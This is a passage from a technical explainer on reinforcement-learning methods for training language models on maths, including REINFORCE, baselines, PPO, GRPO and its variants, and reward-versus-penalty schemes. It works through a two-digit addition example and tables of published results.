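Because every token gets the same score, the update can't distinguish good steps from bad ones. For example, after training, Silberstein's model was asked about a gorilla who starts with 48 bananas, loses half, gains 25, loses 12 and gains 6, which leaves 43. The model correctly worked out 48 ÷ 2 = 24 and 24 + 25 = 49, but then added 12 instead of subtracting it, got 61, and finished with 67.

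In training, this response would score 0, so under plain REINFORCE its two correct steps would get no credit. Silberstein's code subtracts the average score for the question, so if some of the other responses had been correct, this one's adjusted score would have been negative. Training would then have made every token in it less likely, including those in the correct steps. Training can also make incorrect steps more likely, as in the earlier example of two mistakes that cancel out.

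Williams found the multi-step version of REINFORCE especially slow. He attributed this to the same weakness, which he described as "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". Shen and colleagues describe the single score as a coarse signal that adds noise to the updates.

Equal credit still works on average, because sound steps appear more often in successful responses than in failed ones. In the digit version of the sum, half of the responses that begin with 8 are correct, compared with 20% of all responses. The average change in the logit of the opening 8 is therefore 0.40 × (0.50 − 0.20) = +0.12, so the software raises this logit on average without any information about which digit was right. If a token doesn't affect the chance of success, the average change in its logit is zero, although individual trials move it up or down at random.

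This averaging takes many trials because a response with thousands of tokens contains many that did not affect the result, and the full score still raises or lowers the probability of each one.

Shen and colleagues describe a standard way to reduce noise when scores arrive throughout a task. An action can't affect earlier scores, so the software can leave them out of that action's credit without changing the average update. This doesn't help when the only score comes at the end, because every token comes before it. Reinforcement learning can also discount later scores, so that actions shortly before a score get more credit than those long before it. According to Lambert, language model training usually doesn't discount scores, because it treats the whole response as one unit.

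Some methods give tokens different amounts of credit. Proximal policy optimization, for example, trains a separate network to predict the score from each point in the response, which means running a second large model. Developers can also score individual steps (see the section on partial credit).

### What changes inside the network

The example sum has four logits of its own, but a real model calculates the logits for every question from the same parameters. The formulas above give the changes in the logits that would raise the average score, and the software then has to find parameter changes that produce them.

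Li separates this into two factors: the desired change in each logit, which is given by the softmax formula, and how much each logit responds to each parameter, which depends on the design of the network. Multiplying the two factors for each logit and adding the results gives the change for each parameter. The standard algorithm for this is backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from the logits to the earliest layers. Williams showed that it can be combined with REINFORCE when a network's output is random but its internal calculations are not. Language models usually work this way, since the random draw comes after the network has calculated the probabilities.

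The model uses the same parameters for every question, so a trial on one question changes its answers to others. Suppose a single parameter, w, is added to the logit of the answer that has the right ones digit and an extra 1 in the tens column, whether or not the sum has a carry. That answer is correct for 38 + 47 (85) and 26 + 35 (61), but wrong for 31 + 42 (83), which has no carry. Suppose also that the model gives 61 for the second sum with probability 0.20, with the other 0.80 spread over wrong answers, and gives the correct answer to the third sum, 73, with probability 0.90.

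If the model answers 85 and scores 1, and w is the only parameter that can change, w rises by 0.80. This has the following effects:

| Sum | Answer that w affects | Its probability before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 + 47 | 85 (correct) | 0.20 | 0.357 | 0.20 | 0.357 |
| 26 + 35 | 61 (correct) | 0.20 | 0.357 | 0.20 | 0.357 |
| 31 + 42 | 83 (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.90 | 0.848 |

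The model has improved on one sum it didn't attempt and got worse on another. Trials on sums without a carry would push w back down. For example, if the model next answers 73 to the third sum and scores 1, w falls by 0.105, its current probability of answering 83. No value of w suits all three sums, so the model also needs parameters whose effect depends on whether the ones column adds up to 10 or more. Training on a mixture of questions can adjust those parameters too, because both kinds of sum contribute to the same average score.

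Silberstein observed this kind of transfer in a real model. He trained it on one set of GSM8K problems and tested it on 400 others. After 360 steps, pass@1 had risen from 6.75% to 19.5% and pass@8 from 27.5% to around 39%. Both then declined, for reasons he couldn't identify, so he kept the version from step 360. He chose that version using the same 400 problems, which makes the gain look slightly larger than it is.

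When Silberstein always took the model's most likely token instead of sampling, training raised accuracy on GSM8K from 13% to 19%. Part of the larger increase in pass@1 therefore came from making the model's samples more like the answer it gives without sampling.

The score doesn't need to appear in the text the model reads. In Silberstein's set-up, the software runs each finished response through the model a second time to get the token probabilities, and uses the score only as a multiplier in the loss. On the next trial, the model gets the same question, "What is 38 + 47?", with no record of its earlier attempts, and only its parameters have changed.

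## Judging each attempt against other attempts at the same question

Plain REINFORCE multiplies each update by the raw score. Most current methods first subtract a baseline, an estimate of the score the model would normally get on that question. Researchers call the difference the advantage. Training then makes responses that score above the baseline more likely and those that score below it less likely.

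### Why raw scores make noisy updates

When 85 scores 1 and every other answer scores 0, the logit of 85 rises by an average of 0.16 per trial. If a developer adds 10 points to every score, so that 85 earns 11 and every other answer earns 10, the average change is still +0.16, but single trials move the logits much more. If the model answers 75, the software raises the logit of 75 by 10 × 0.50 = 5 and lowers that of 85 by 10 × 0.20 = 2, even though 75 is wrong. The changes caused by the extra 10 points cancel only over many trials.

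| Scores | Change in the logit of 85 when the model answers 85 | When it answers anything else | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | +0.80 | 0 | +0.16 | 0.32 |
| 11 and 10 | +8.80 | −2.00 | +0.16 | 4.32 |
| 1 and 0, minus a baseline of 0.20 | +0.64 | +0.04 | +0.16 | 0.24 |

Averaging over 16 trials divides the standard deviation by four. With scores of 11 and 10, the resulting standard deviation is 1.08, almost seven times the average change. Offsets like this occur because a reward model's scores have no natural zero.

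The last row shows that a baseline also helps on the ordinary scale. Subtracting the model's accuracy of 0.20 cuts the variance of a single update, summed over all four logits, by about a third. The best constant for this sum, 0.28, reduces it only slightly more.

### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

Subtracting a constant b from every score changes the average update by −b times the average gradient of log p. That average is zero:

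average gradient of log p = sum of p × gradient of log p = sum of the gradients of p

= gradient of (sum of p) = gradient of 1 = 0

The first line uses the identity from the previous section, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities add up to 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of this proof for single tokens. The baseline can differ between questions, and even between positions in a response, as long as it doesn't depend on the token the model picks at that position.

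The proof also shows that scoring answers +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 changes only the size of the updates. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses +1 and −1. Each score on this scale is twice the score on the 1-and-0 scale, minus 1, so an average of 0.20 becomes −0.60. Subtracting the average removes the −1, so the advantages of right and wrong answers go from 0.80 and −0.20 to 1.60 and −0.40. The updates are twice as large, which a developer can cancel by halving the learning rate.

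### Three ways to set the baseline

The software doesn't know the model's true accuracy on a question, so it has to estimate the baseline.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes the baseline from the score-predicting network mentioned earlier, called the value model. Each token gets its own advantage, based on how much the prediction changes:

δ = score received at this token + γ × value after the token − value before it

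advantage = δ for this token + γλ × δ for the next + (γλ)² × δ for the one after + …

Here γ is the discount on later scores, which language model training usually sets to 1, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later changes count. In the digit version of the sum, a perfect value model would predict 0.20 before the first digit and 0.50 after an 8. Suppose the model answers 84 and scores 0. With λ = 0, the 8 gets an advantage of 0.50 − 0.20 = +0.30 and the 4 gets 0 − 0.50 = −0.50, so the update rewards the correct digit and penalises the wrong one. With λ = 1, the 8 gets the final score minus the prediction before it, 0 − 0.20 = −0.20.

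A low λ assigns credit more precisely but relies on accurate value predictions. If the value model wrongly predicted 0.10 after an 8, the update would penalise every opening 8. With λ = 1, the value model serves only as a baseline, so its errors add noise without changing the average update.

The value model takes a lot of memory and computation. Lambert counts it as the fourth large model in PPO, alongside the model being trained, the reward model and a frozen copy of the original model, and it has to be trained too. Dropping it saves memory, so training needs fewer processors.

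The other two methods estimate the baseline from a group of responses to the same question. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each response's score with the mean score of the others. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, subtracts the mean of the whole group from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

| Method | Advantage of a response in a group of G | Main cost |
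|---|---|---|
| PPO, with λ = 1 | score − value model's prediction | a second large model to train |
| Leave-one-out | score − mean of the other G − 1 scores | G responses to every question |
| GRPO | (score − mean of all G scores) ÷ standard deviation of the scores | G responses to every question |

The compute needed to sample responses to a question grows in proportion to the size of the group. Each response is used in the update as well as for comparison, but with larger groups, a fixed amount of compute covers fewer questions.

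GRPO's baseline includes the response's own score, which seems to break the rule that a baseline mustn't depend on the response. The effect turns out to be harmless. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that

score − group mean = (G − 1) ÷ G × (score − mean of the others)

In a group of eight, subtracting the mean of all eight rewards makes every advantage 7/8 as large as subtracting the leave-one-out mean of the other seven. A slightly higher learning rate offsets this. The main difference between the two methods is that only one divides by the standard deviation.

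### Eight attempts at the sum

Suppose the model answers 38 + 47 eight times and gives 85 twice, 75 four times, and 84 and 715 once each. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Dividing these advantages by the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, gives +1.73 and −0.58.

Because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the average change in an answer's logit is simply the sum of the advantages of the responses that gave it, divided by eight:

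| Answer | Times sampled | Change in logit, undivided | New probability | Change in logit, divided | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 2 | +0.188 | 0.248 | +0.433 | 0.321 |
| 75 | 4 | −0.125 | 0.453 | −0.289 | 0.389 |
| 84 | 1 | −0.031 | 0.199 | −0.072 | 0.193 |
| 715 | 1 | −0.031 | 0.100 | −0.072 | 0.097 |

The undivided changes are close to the true averages from the previous section, which were +0.16, −0.10, −0.04 and −0.02. Wrong answers now contribute directly to the update, whereas without a baseline, their score of 0 meant they changed nothing.

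The divided change for 85 equals the standard deviation because of a rule that Bay and Yearick prove for scores of 1 and 0. Under this rule, the GRPO update for a question is the standard deviation times a difference. That difference is the average gradient of log p over the correct responses minus the average over the incorrect ones. Without the division, the multiplier is the standard deviation squared, here 0.188. If k of G responses are correct, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k)) ÷ G, which is largest when half the group is correct and zero when all the scores are the same.

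### Groups that produce no update

If all eight responses are wrong, the mean score is 0 and so is every advantage. If all eight are right, the mean is 1 and every advantage is again 0. Dividing by the standard deviation would mean dividing zero by zero, so the software typically adds a tiny number to the denominator and gets zero. At accuracy p, the chance of such a group is p^G + (1 − p)^G:

| Accuracy | All eight wrong | All eight right | No update |
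|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.923 | 0.000 | 0.923 |
| 0.20 | 0.168 | 0.000 | 0.168 |
| 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 0.95 | 0.000 | 0.663 | 0.663 |

A value model doesn't have this gap. If it predicts 0.20 and all eight responses score 0, each one gets an advantage of −0.20.

Bay and Yearick estimated how common such groups are using Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that the model Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of four, 59% of problems would produce no update. The share would fall to 44% with groups of eight, 32% with 16 and 17% with 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%. The model failed every attempt on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded every time on 7.2%, and Bay and Yearick conclude that no group size would help with these. This conclusion is too strong, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time still has a 53%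 chance of failing it 64 times in a row.

As the model improves during training, more groups are entirely correct, so fewer questions in each batch contribute and the update gets noisier. *DAPO* deals with this by sampling extra questions and discarding those whose responses are all right or all wrong, until the batch is full. In a series of runs that added one technique at a time, this step came last and raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 42% to 50%, though the gain might have been different if the techniques had been added in another order.

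Replacing discarded groups takes more sampling. For questions with an accuracy of 0.01, the software would discard about 12 groups of eight responses for every one it kept. *DAPO* reports that training still reached the same accuracy sooner, and argues that the extra responses need not add much time because a few very long responses usually determine how long sampling takes.

Discarding groups also biases the advantages in the groups that are kept. A kept group of eight has at least one correct response, so its mean is at least 0.125. At a true accuracy of 0.01, a correct response should have an advantage of 0.99, but in a kept group it gets at most 0.875. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that these advantages are too low for correct answers to hard questions, and that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix this. With the division, the advantage should be 9.95,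 but a group of eight gives at most 2.65. The bias is in individual advantages. Without the division, the average gradient over all groups is still 7/8 of the true gradient if discarded groups count as zero.

*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) disputes that all-wrong groups are useless. Some of its methods give every response in such a group a fixed negative advantage, such as −1. On number puzzles, setting this advantage to zero made training less stable and lowered the final accuracy. But in another experiment, the starting model solved only 1.3% of GSM8K problems and the all-wrong groups dominated the update, so the researchers ignored those groups for the first 50 to 100 steps.

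### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Dividing makes the advantages larger, and it does so by different factors for different groups:

| Correct out of eight | Standard deviation | Divided advantage, right | Divided advantage, wrong | Update size, undivided | Update size, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.109 | 0.331 |
| 2 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.188 | 0.433 |
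| 4 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 7 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.109 | 0.331 |

Without the division, a group with one correct response produces an update 44% as large as that of an evenly split group, and the division raises this to 66%. Very hard and very easy questions therefore gain influence relative to those of medium difficulty.

GRPO makes a larger update from an evenly split group than from one where almost all responses get the same score. The average size of an advantage is 1.00 in an even split and 0.66 in a seven-to-one group. Verma describes GRPO as giving the seven-to-one kind of group larger advantages, but that is true only of the one response that differs from the rest, whose advantage is 2.65 in size.

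With large groups, the division also makes GRPO maximise the average of 2 arcsin √p over the questions, instead of average accuracy. An extra percentage point of accuracy on a question is then weighted by 1 ÷ √(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at an accuracy of 0.50 and 4.6 at 0.05 or 0.95. Bay and Yearick calculate that, on the Big-Math problems, questions with accuracy below 0.10 or above 0.90 would contribute 24.7% of the total update with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose less, from 14.3% to 17.0%, because many groups at these extremes produce no update.

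Liu and colleagues object to this reweighting as a bias and recommend leaving out the division by the standard deviation. They call the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It also drops GRPO's division of each response's update by its length, because that division weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. With an advantage of −0.58, a wrong response of 100 tokens gets −0.0058 per token, while one of 1,000 tokens gets only −0.00058. In experiments on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Dr. GRPO kept accuracy about the same and made wrong responses much shorter. But Liu and colleagues removed both divisions at once, and removing the division by length would be expected to shorten wrong responses, so the experiments show little about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

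When scores have several parts, dividing by the standard deviation can also make a small bonus for format affect the update as much as a correct answer would. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but four earn 0.1 for format. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the divided advantages are +1 and −1, the same as in a group with four right and four wrong answers.

The argument for dividing by the standard deviation is that it speeds up learning on hard questions. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the hardest quarter of questions reached an average accuracy of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. But each simulated question had its own single parameter, so learning on one question could not affect another, whereas in a language model it would. Dividing also at least doubles every update, because the standard deviation of 1 and 0 scores never exceeds 0.5, and this alone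 could explain part of the gap. Heckel and colleagues found little difference between GRPO and leave-one-out on real models. Both methods reached about 0.74 on the number puzzles and performed similarly on two sets of maths problems.

### Dividing by the mean, and other weightings

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) introduces MaxRL, which divides by the mean score instead. For the group with two correct responses out of eight, the advantages become 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = +3 for correct responses and −0.25 ÷ 0.25 = −1 for incorrect ones. The aim is to maximise the average of log p, as supervised training does, rather than the average of p, where p is the model's probability of answering a question correctly. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so improvements on hard questions, where p is small, count for more.

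This objective also has a link to pass@k. As *RL2ML* (2026) sets out, the gradient of log p equals the gradient of

pass@1 + pass@2 ÷ 2 + pass@3 ÷ 3 + …

Ordinary training uses only the first term. MaxRL with groups of G responses covers the first G − 1 terms, so larger groups bring the objective closer to log p as well as reducing noise. The weights on an extra percentage point of accuracy are:

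| Accuracy | No division | GRPO, large groups | MaxRL, groups of eight | MaxRL, large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

GRPO favours the easiest and hardest questions, whereas MaxRL favours only the hardest. In maze tasks with a small model, MaxRL with 16 responses per maze outperformed GRPO with 128. On GSM8K, GRPO and leave-one-out peaked after about 10 passes over the data, and MaxRL overtook them at about 30. Tajwar and colleagues also trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 maths problems. MaxRL's single-attempt accuracy matched or beat GRPO's on all four tests, and its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the untrained model's in seven of eight comparisons.

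One of the weightings that Heckel and colleagues tested has the same formula as MaxRL for every group with at least one correct response. The two papers differ on groups with no correct response, which Tajwar and colleagues drop because that worked better in their experiments. Heckel and colleagues found that the benefit of favouring hard questions depends on the starting model. When the model began at 0.025 on the number puzzles, two of their weightings that favour hard questions reached about 0.80, against 0.74 for GRPO. These weightings made no meaningful difference for models that had been through supervised fine-tuning and began at 0.3 to 0.4, probably because few very hard questions remained.

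*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation but reduces the influence of easy questions. It multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − share correct)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5. With two correct responses out of eight, the factor is √0.75 = 0.87, so the advantage of each correct response shrinks from +1.73 to +1.50 and that of each wrong response from −0.58 to −0.50. With seven correct, the factor is 0.35, and the one wrong response gets −0.94 instead of −2.65.

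They are concerned that a group can reinforce common correct solutions while missing rare ones. Suppose the model reaches 85 by a usual method with probability 0.18 and by an unusual one with probability 0.02. The chance that a group produces an update without including the unusual method is 0.29 for groups of two, 0.68 for eight, 0.52 for 32 and 0.08 for 128. The chance is lower for very small groups because they often produce no update, and for very large ones because they usually include the unusual method.

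Results from a model with 7 billion parameters follow a similar pattern. The figures are averages over six sets of maths problems:

| Training | Responses per question | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| GRPO, lower learning rate | 8 | 37.8% | 69.2% |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

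F-GRPO with eight responses matched the pass@256 of GRPO with 32. But most of its improvement over GRPO with eight responses seems to come from making smaller updates. When Plyusov and colleagues lowered GRPO's learning rate to match the average size of F-GRPO's advantages, that alone recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points of pass@256. F-GRPO still scored 1.1 points higher on pass@256 than this lower-rate GRPO, and 0.8 points higher on pass@1. The weighting raised average pass@256 on maths by 0.3 to 8.1 points in all nine combinations of three models and three training methods.

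## Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones compared

Once the software subtracts a baseline from the scores, each update makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. Researchers have separated these two effects by training models with only rewards or only penalties.

### One penalty on the example sum

Suppose the model answers 75 and the score is −1. The rule for a single sample is the same as before, with a negative score. The logit of 75 changes by −1 × (1 − 0.50) = −0.50, and every other answer's logit rises by that answer's own probability, which is 0.20 for 85 and 84 and 0.10 for 715. The table compares this with the reward for 85 from the earlier section and with a penalty for 84:

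| Answer | Before | After 85 scores +1 | After 75 scores −1 | After 84 scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.20 | 0.444 | 0.271 | 0.192 |
| 75 | 0.50 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.650 |
| 84 | 0.20 | 0.163 | 0.271 | 0.071 |
| 715 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.122 | 0.087 |

The penalty lowers the probability of 75 by 0.164, but the correct answer, 85, gains only 0.071 of that. The wrong answer 84 gains just as much because it started out as likely as 85, and 715 gains the rest. Unlike a reward, which raises the probability of a particular answer, a penalty spreads the probability it removes across the other answers according to how likely the model already found them.

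The last column shows how this can backfire. When 84 scores −1, the logit of 75 rises by 0.50, more than any other, so the model's most common mistake becomes even more common. The probability of 85 falls slightly even though its logit rises.

### Rewards and penalties have the same average effect

The averages of these single updates are identical, although the updates themselves are very different. If wrong answers score −1 and right ones 0, the average score is −0.80, and the average change in the logit of 85 is 0.20 × (0 + 0.80) = +0.16. The change for 75 is 0.50 × (−1 + 0.80) = −0.10. Scores of 1 and 0 gave the same figures because the two scales differ only by a constant.

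In fact, any fixed pair of scores for right and wrong amounts to scoring 1 and 0 with some baseline, apart from the overall size of the updates:

| Score if right | Score if wrong | Equivalent baseline | Size of average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Rewards and penalties differ in how noisy their updates are. Suppose a model has become 95% accurate on the sum, and reaches 85 by a usual method with probability 0.70 and by an unusual one with probability 0.25. With rewards alone, the gap between the two methods' logits grows by 0.55 whenever the model uses the usual method and shrinks by 1.45 whenever it uses the unusual one. With penalties alone, the gap changes only after a wrong answer, when it grows by 0.45. The average change is +0.02 per trial in both cases, but the standard deviation is 0.86 with rewards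 and 0.10 with penalties. These random changes can make a good method so rare that the model stops using it.

At low accuracy, by contrast, updates vary more with penalties than with rewards. At the starting probabilities of the example sum, the variance of one update, summed over the four logits, is 0.43 with penalties alone and 0.15 with rewards alone. Penalties should therefore work best for a model that is already right most of the time.

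### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested rewarding and penalising separately on 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Each batch contained eight sampled responses to each of 1,024 problems. One run trained only on the correct responses, each scored +1, and another only on the incorrect ones, each scored −1. Neither run subtracted the average score, since that would have turned every score into 0. For comparison, they also used GRPO and PPO, which train on both kinds of response.

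The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and extensive training in maths. Its results on the MATH test problems were:

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 88.4% | 96.9% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 90.1% | 96.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 88.4% | 95.5% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 89.6% | 96.3% |
| Small rewards, full penalties | 76.6% | 90.2% | 96.7% |

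Penalising wrong answers alone raised single-attempt accuracy by 12.5 points, within a point of GRPO and PPO, and left pass@256 unchanged. Rewarding right answers alone gave a similar single-attempt gain but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. At four attempts, the model trained only on rewards already did worse than the untrained model, at 81.6% against 83.7%.

The single-attempt ranking was different on AIME 2025, where rewards alone scored 11.6% and penalties alone scored 10.0%. With 256 attempts, rewards alone scored 43.3% and penalties alone scored 53.3%. That gap is only three problems, because AIME has 30, but the result was similar on AMC23, another competition set, where rewards alone scored 92.5% and penalties alone scored 100%.

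The second model, Qwen3-4B, has an optional "thinking" mode, in which it writes long working before it answers. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with this mode off. Penalties alone raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% that the model already achieved in thinking mode. Rewards alone gave no improvement and clearly worsened the MATH and AMC23 results. The researchers think that rewards strengthened whatever way of answering was already dominant, while penalties let the model switch to a better one it already had.

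These differences are surprising, since the averages are supposed to be the same. The paper's two objectives differ only by a constant, because the probabilities of right and wrong responses add up to 1. The different results must therefore come from practical details, such as finite samples, several updates from each batch, and dividing each response's update by its length. The noise calculation above fits the results, because the main model was right on most MATH problems from the start, but the experiments didn't test this explanation.

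### The update to each token

Zhu and colleagues explain their results with the gradient for a single token. The loss in their analysis uses the probability of the sampled token, where REINFORCE uses its logarithm. If the sampled token has probability p and the score is +1 or −1, the changes are proportional to

sampled token's logit: score × p × (1 − p)

any other token's logit: −score × p × (that token's own probability)

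REINFORCE gives the same expressions without the first p. If we treat each answer as one token, a penalty for 75 under REINFORCE lowers its logit by 0.50 and its probability to 0.336. With the first p included, the logit would fall by 0.25 and the probability to 0.416. The difference is larger for rare choices. A penalty for 715 lowers its logit by 0.90 under REINFORCE, but would lower it by 0.09 with the first p included.

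However, the loss used in the experiments divides the token's current probability by its probability when the model produced the response. These probabilities are equal at the first update from a batch, so the extra p cancels and the REINFORCE formulas apply. The worked penalty above therefore describes the experiments better than the formulas in the paper's main text.

The paper's main conclusions hold for both versions. Because of the factor 1 − p, a penalty barely affects tokens to which the model gives high probability. If a token in a wrong response had probability 0.99, its logit falls by only 0.01, so penalising wrong arithmetic doesn't make the model unlearn grammar. The other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their probabilities, so plausible alternatives gain more than implausible ones. Penalties for a mistake stop once the model no longer makes it, whereas rewards keep pushing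 up correct responses that the model already gives reliably.

The second property's usefulness depends on how good the model's preferences are. In the example sum, the most plausible alternative to 84 is 75, which is also wrong.

### Small rewards with full penalties

One compromise is to score a right answer +0.1 and a wrong one −1. On MATH, this method tied with PPO for the best single-attempt accuracy, and its score at 256 attempts (pass@256) was within 0.2 points of the untrained model's. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 of 56.7% was the highest of any method tested.

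The small reward also seems to keep training stable. In an appendix on limitations, Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy drops noticeably after hundreds of updates of penalty-only training, but not with the compromise. They suggest that penalties alone may be more useful as a warm-up before ordinary training.

According to the same appendix, the experiments concentrate on Qwen models, which are unusually strong at maths. A weaker model may give the correct answer very little probability to begin with. Suppose the example sum started with probabilities of 0.001 for 85, the correct answer, 0.599 for 75, 0.25 for 84 and 0.15 for 715. Penalising 75 would lower its probability by 0.152, but only about 0.0001 of that would go to 85. This fits Heckel and colleagues' decision to ignore all-wrong groups early in training when the starting model was very weak.

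The appendix also doesn't show what happens when scores aren't simply right or wrong. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EAPO*, using open-ended medical questions and the model Qwen3-8B. Because the questions had no single correct answer, they rewarded responses that scored at or above the group's mean and penalised those below it. On one of two test sets, a judge model rated the reward-only model 0.783, GRPO 0.649 and the penalty-only model 0.544. The penalty-only model did better on similarity to a reference answer, but its average over all the measures was the lowest of the three, at 0.510 against 0.539 for both others. Penalties alone are evidently a poorer substitute for full training when there are many ways to give a bad answer.

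Zeng and colleagues also tried a range of weights. On the other test set, the best results came from making penalties five times as heavy as rewards. Heavier penalties had also worked on maths, at a ratio of ten. For overlap with the reference answer, the fivefold setting scored 0.337, slightly above penalties alone at 0.327 and GRPO, for which the paper gives two different figures, 0.312 and 0.301. When the researchers kept the reward at full weight and multiplied the penalty by five, the training score was the highest of all but fluctuated widely late in the run.

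### Different weights for hard and easy questions

A fixed ratio of rewards to penalties treats every question alike. Gu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Advantage Modulation Calibrates Entropy Dynamics in RLVR*, made the ratio depend on the share p of the group that is correct:

advantage of a right response = ((1 − p) ÷ p)^a

advantage of a wrong response = −(p ÷ (1 − p))^b

If a and b are both 0, every response gets +1 or −1. If both are 0.5, the formulas are the same as GRPO's. The new method, AsymGRPO, lets them differ, and the best setting in the experiments was a = 0.9 and b = 0.4. In a group of eight, this gives:

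| Correct out of eight | Advantage, right | Advantage, wrong | Equivalent baseline | GRPO's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5.76 | −0.46 | 0.07 | 0.125 |
| 2 | +2.69 | −0.64 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.17 | −2.18 | 0.93 | 0.875 |

Scoring correct answers +0.1 and wrong ones −1 is equivalent to using a baseline of 0.91 on every question. AsymGRPO is similar on easy questions, where it also gives small rewards and large penalties. On hard questions it does the opposite, giving a rare correct answer a very large reward and hardly penalising wrong ones. The noise calculation supports AsymGRPO's approach on hard questions, because penalties are noisiest when most responses are wrong.

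Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same 7,500 MATH problems and averaged its accuracy over five sets of maths problems:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Fixed advantages of +1 and −1 | 53.7% |
| Only the penalties vary with p | 54.5% |
| Only the rewards vary with p | 55.3% |
| GRPO | 56.5% |
| AsymGRPO with a = b = 0.7 | 57.1% |
| AsymGRPO with a = 0.9, b = 0.4 | 59.4% |

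Separate exponents look useful, and two other models scored a little over 2 points higher with them than with GRPO. But raising b from 0.4 to 0.5 reduced the best result from 59.4% to 56.6%, almost the same as GRPO. Such a small change shouldn't matter so much, so the 59.4% is probably partly due to luck in choosing the best of many settings. The experiments measured accuracy but not pass@k, so they don't show whether large rewards on hard questions would reduce the variety that penalties preserved in the earlier experiments.

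The two papers' findings on how varied the model's answers are seem to conflict but are consistent. Zhu and colleagues found that answers stayed varied with penalties and became uniform with rewards. Gu and colleagues, whose runs all included both rewards and penalties, found that answers were more varied than with fixed advantages when the rewards depended on p, and less varied when the penalties did. Dependence on p shrinks rewards on easy questions, where they would mostly reinforce what the model already does, and shrinks penalties on hard questions, where they push the model away from its usual wrong answers.

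Weaker penalties on hard questions may also help because wrong responses often share much of their working with right ones, so penalising a wrong response makes both less likely. To check this, Gu and colleagues measured how much each update raised the log-probability of correct responses. The increase grew as b went from 0 to 0.5, but at 0.75 it was smaller than with fixed penalties, perhaps because the penalties were too weak to move the model away from its common mistakes.

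### Penalising only from the first error

The digit version of the sum shows how a penalty can damage correct work. The wrong answer 84 begins with a correct 8. If the whole response scores −1, the logit of the opening 8 falls by 0.60 and that of the opening 7 rises by 0.60. If the penalty applies only to the 4, the first digit isn't affected:

| Answer | Before | Penalty on both digits of 84 | Penalty on the 4 only |
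|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.20 | 0.122 | 0.292 |
| 75 | 0.50 | 0.694 | 0.500 |
| 84 | 0.20 | 0.045 | 0.108 |
| 715 | 0.10 | 0.139 | 0.100 |

The first penalty makes the correct answer less likely and the second makes it more likely, although both are responses to the same mistake.

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to real models with a method called VPPO. A second model rates each step of a wrong response, and the first step rated below 0.8 counts as the first error. Of 3,000 wrong responses, 88% had at least one correct step before the error, and these steps made up 34% of the response on average.

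A failed attempt can contain correct steps worth keeping. On 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the model failed 32 times in a row but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct part of a failed attempt. The extra attempts alone could account for some of these successes, because the researchers sampled 32 continuations from each correct part.

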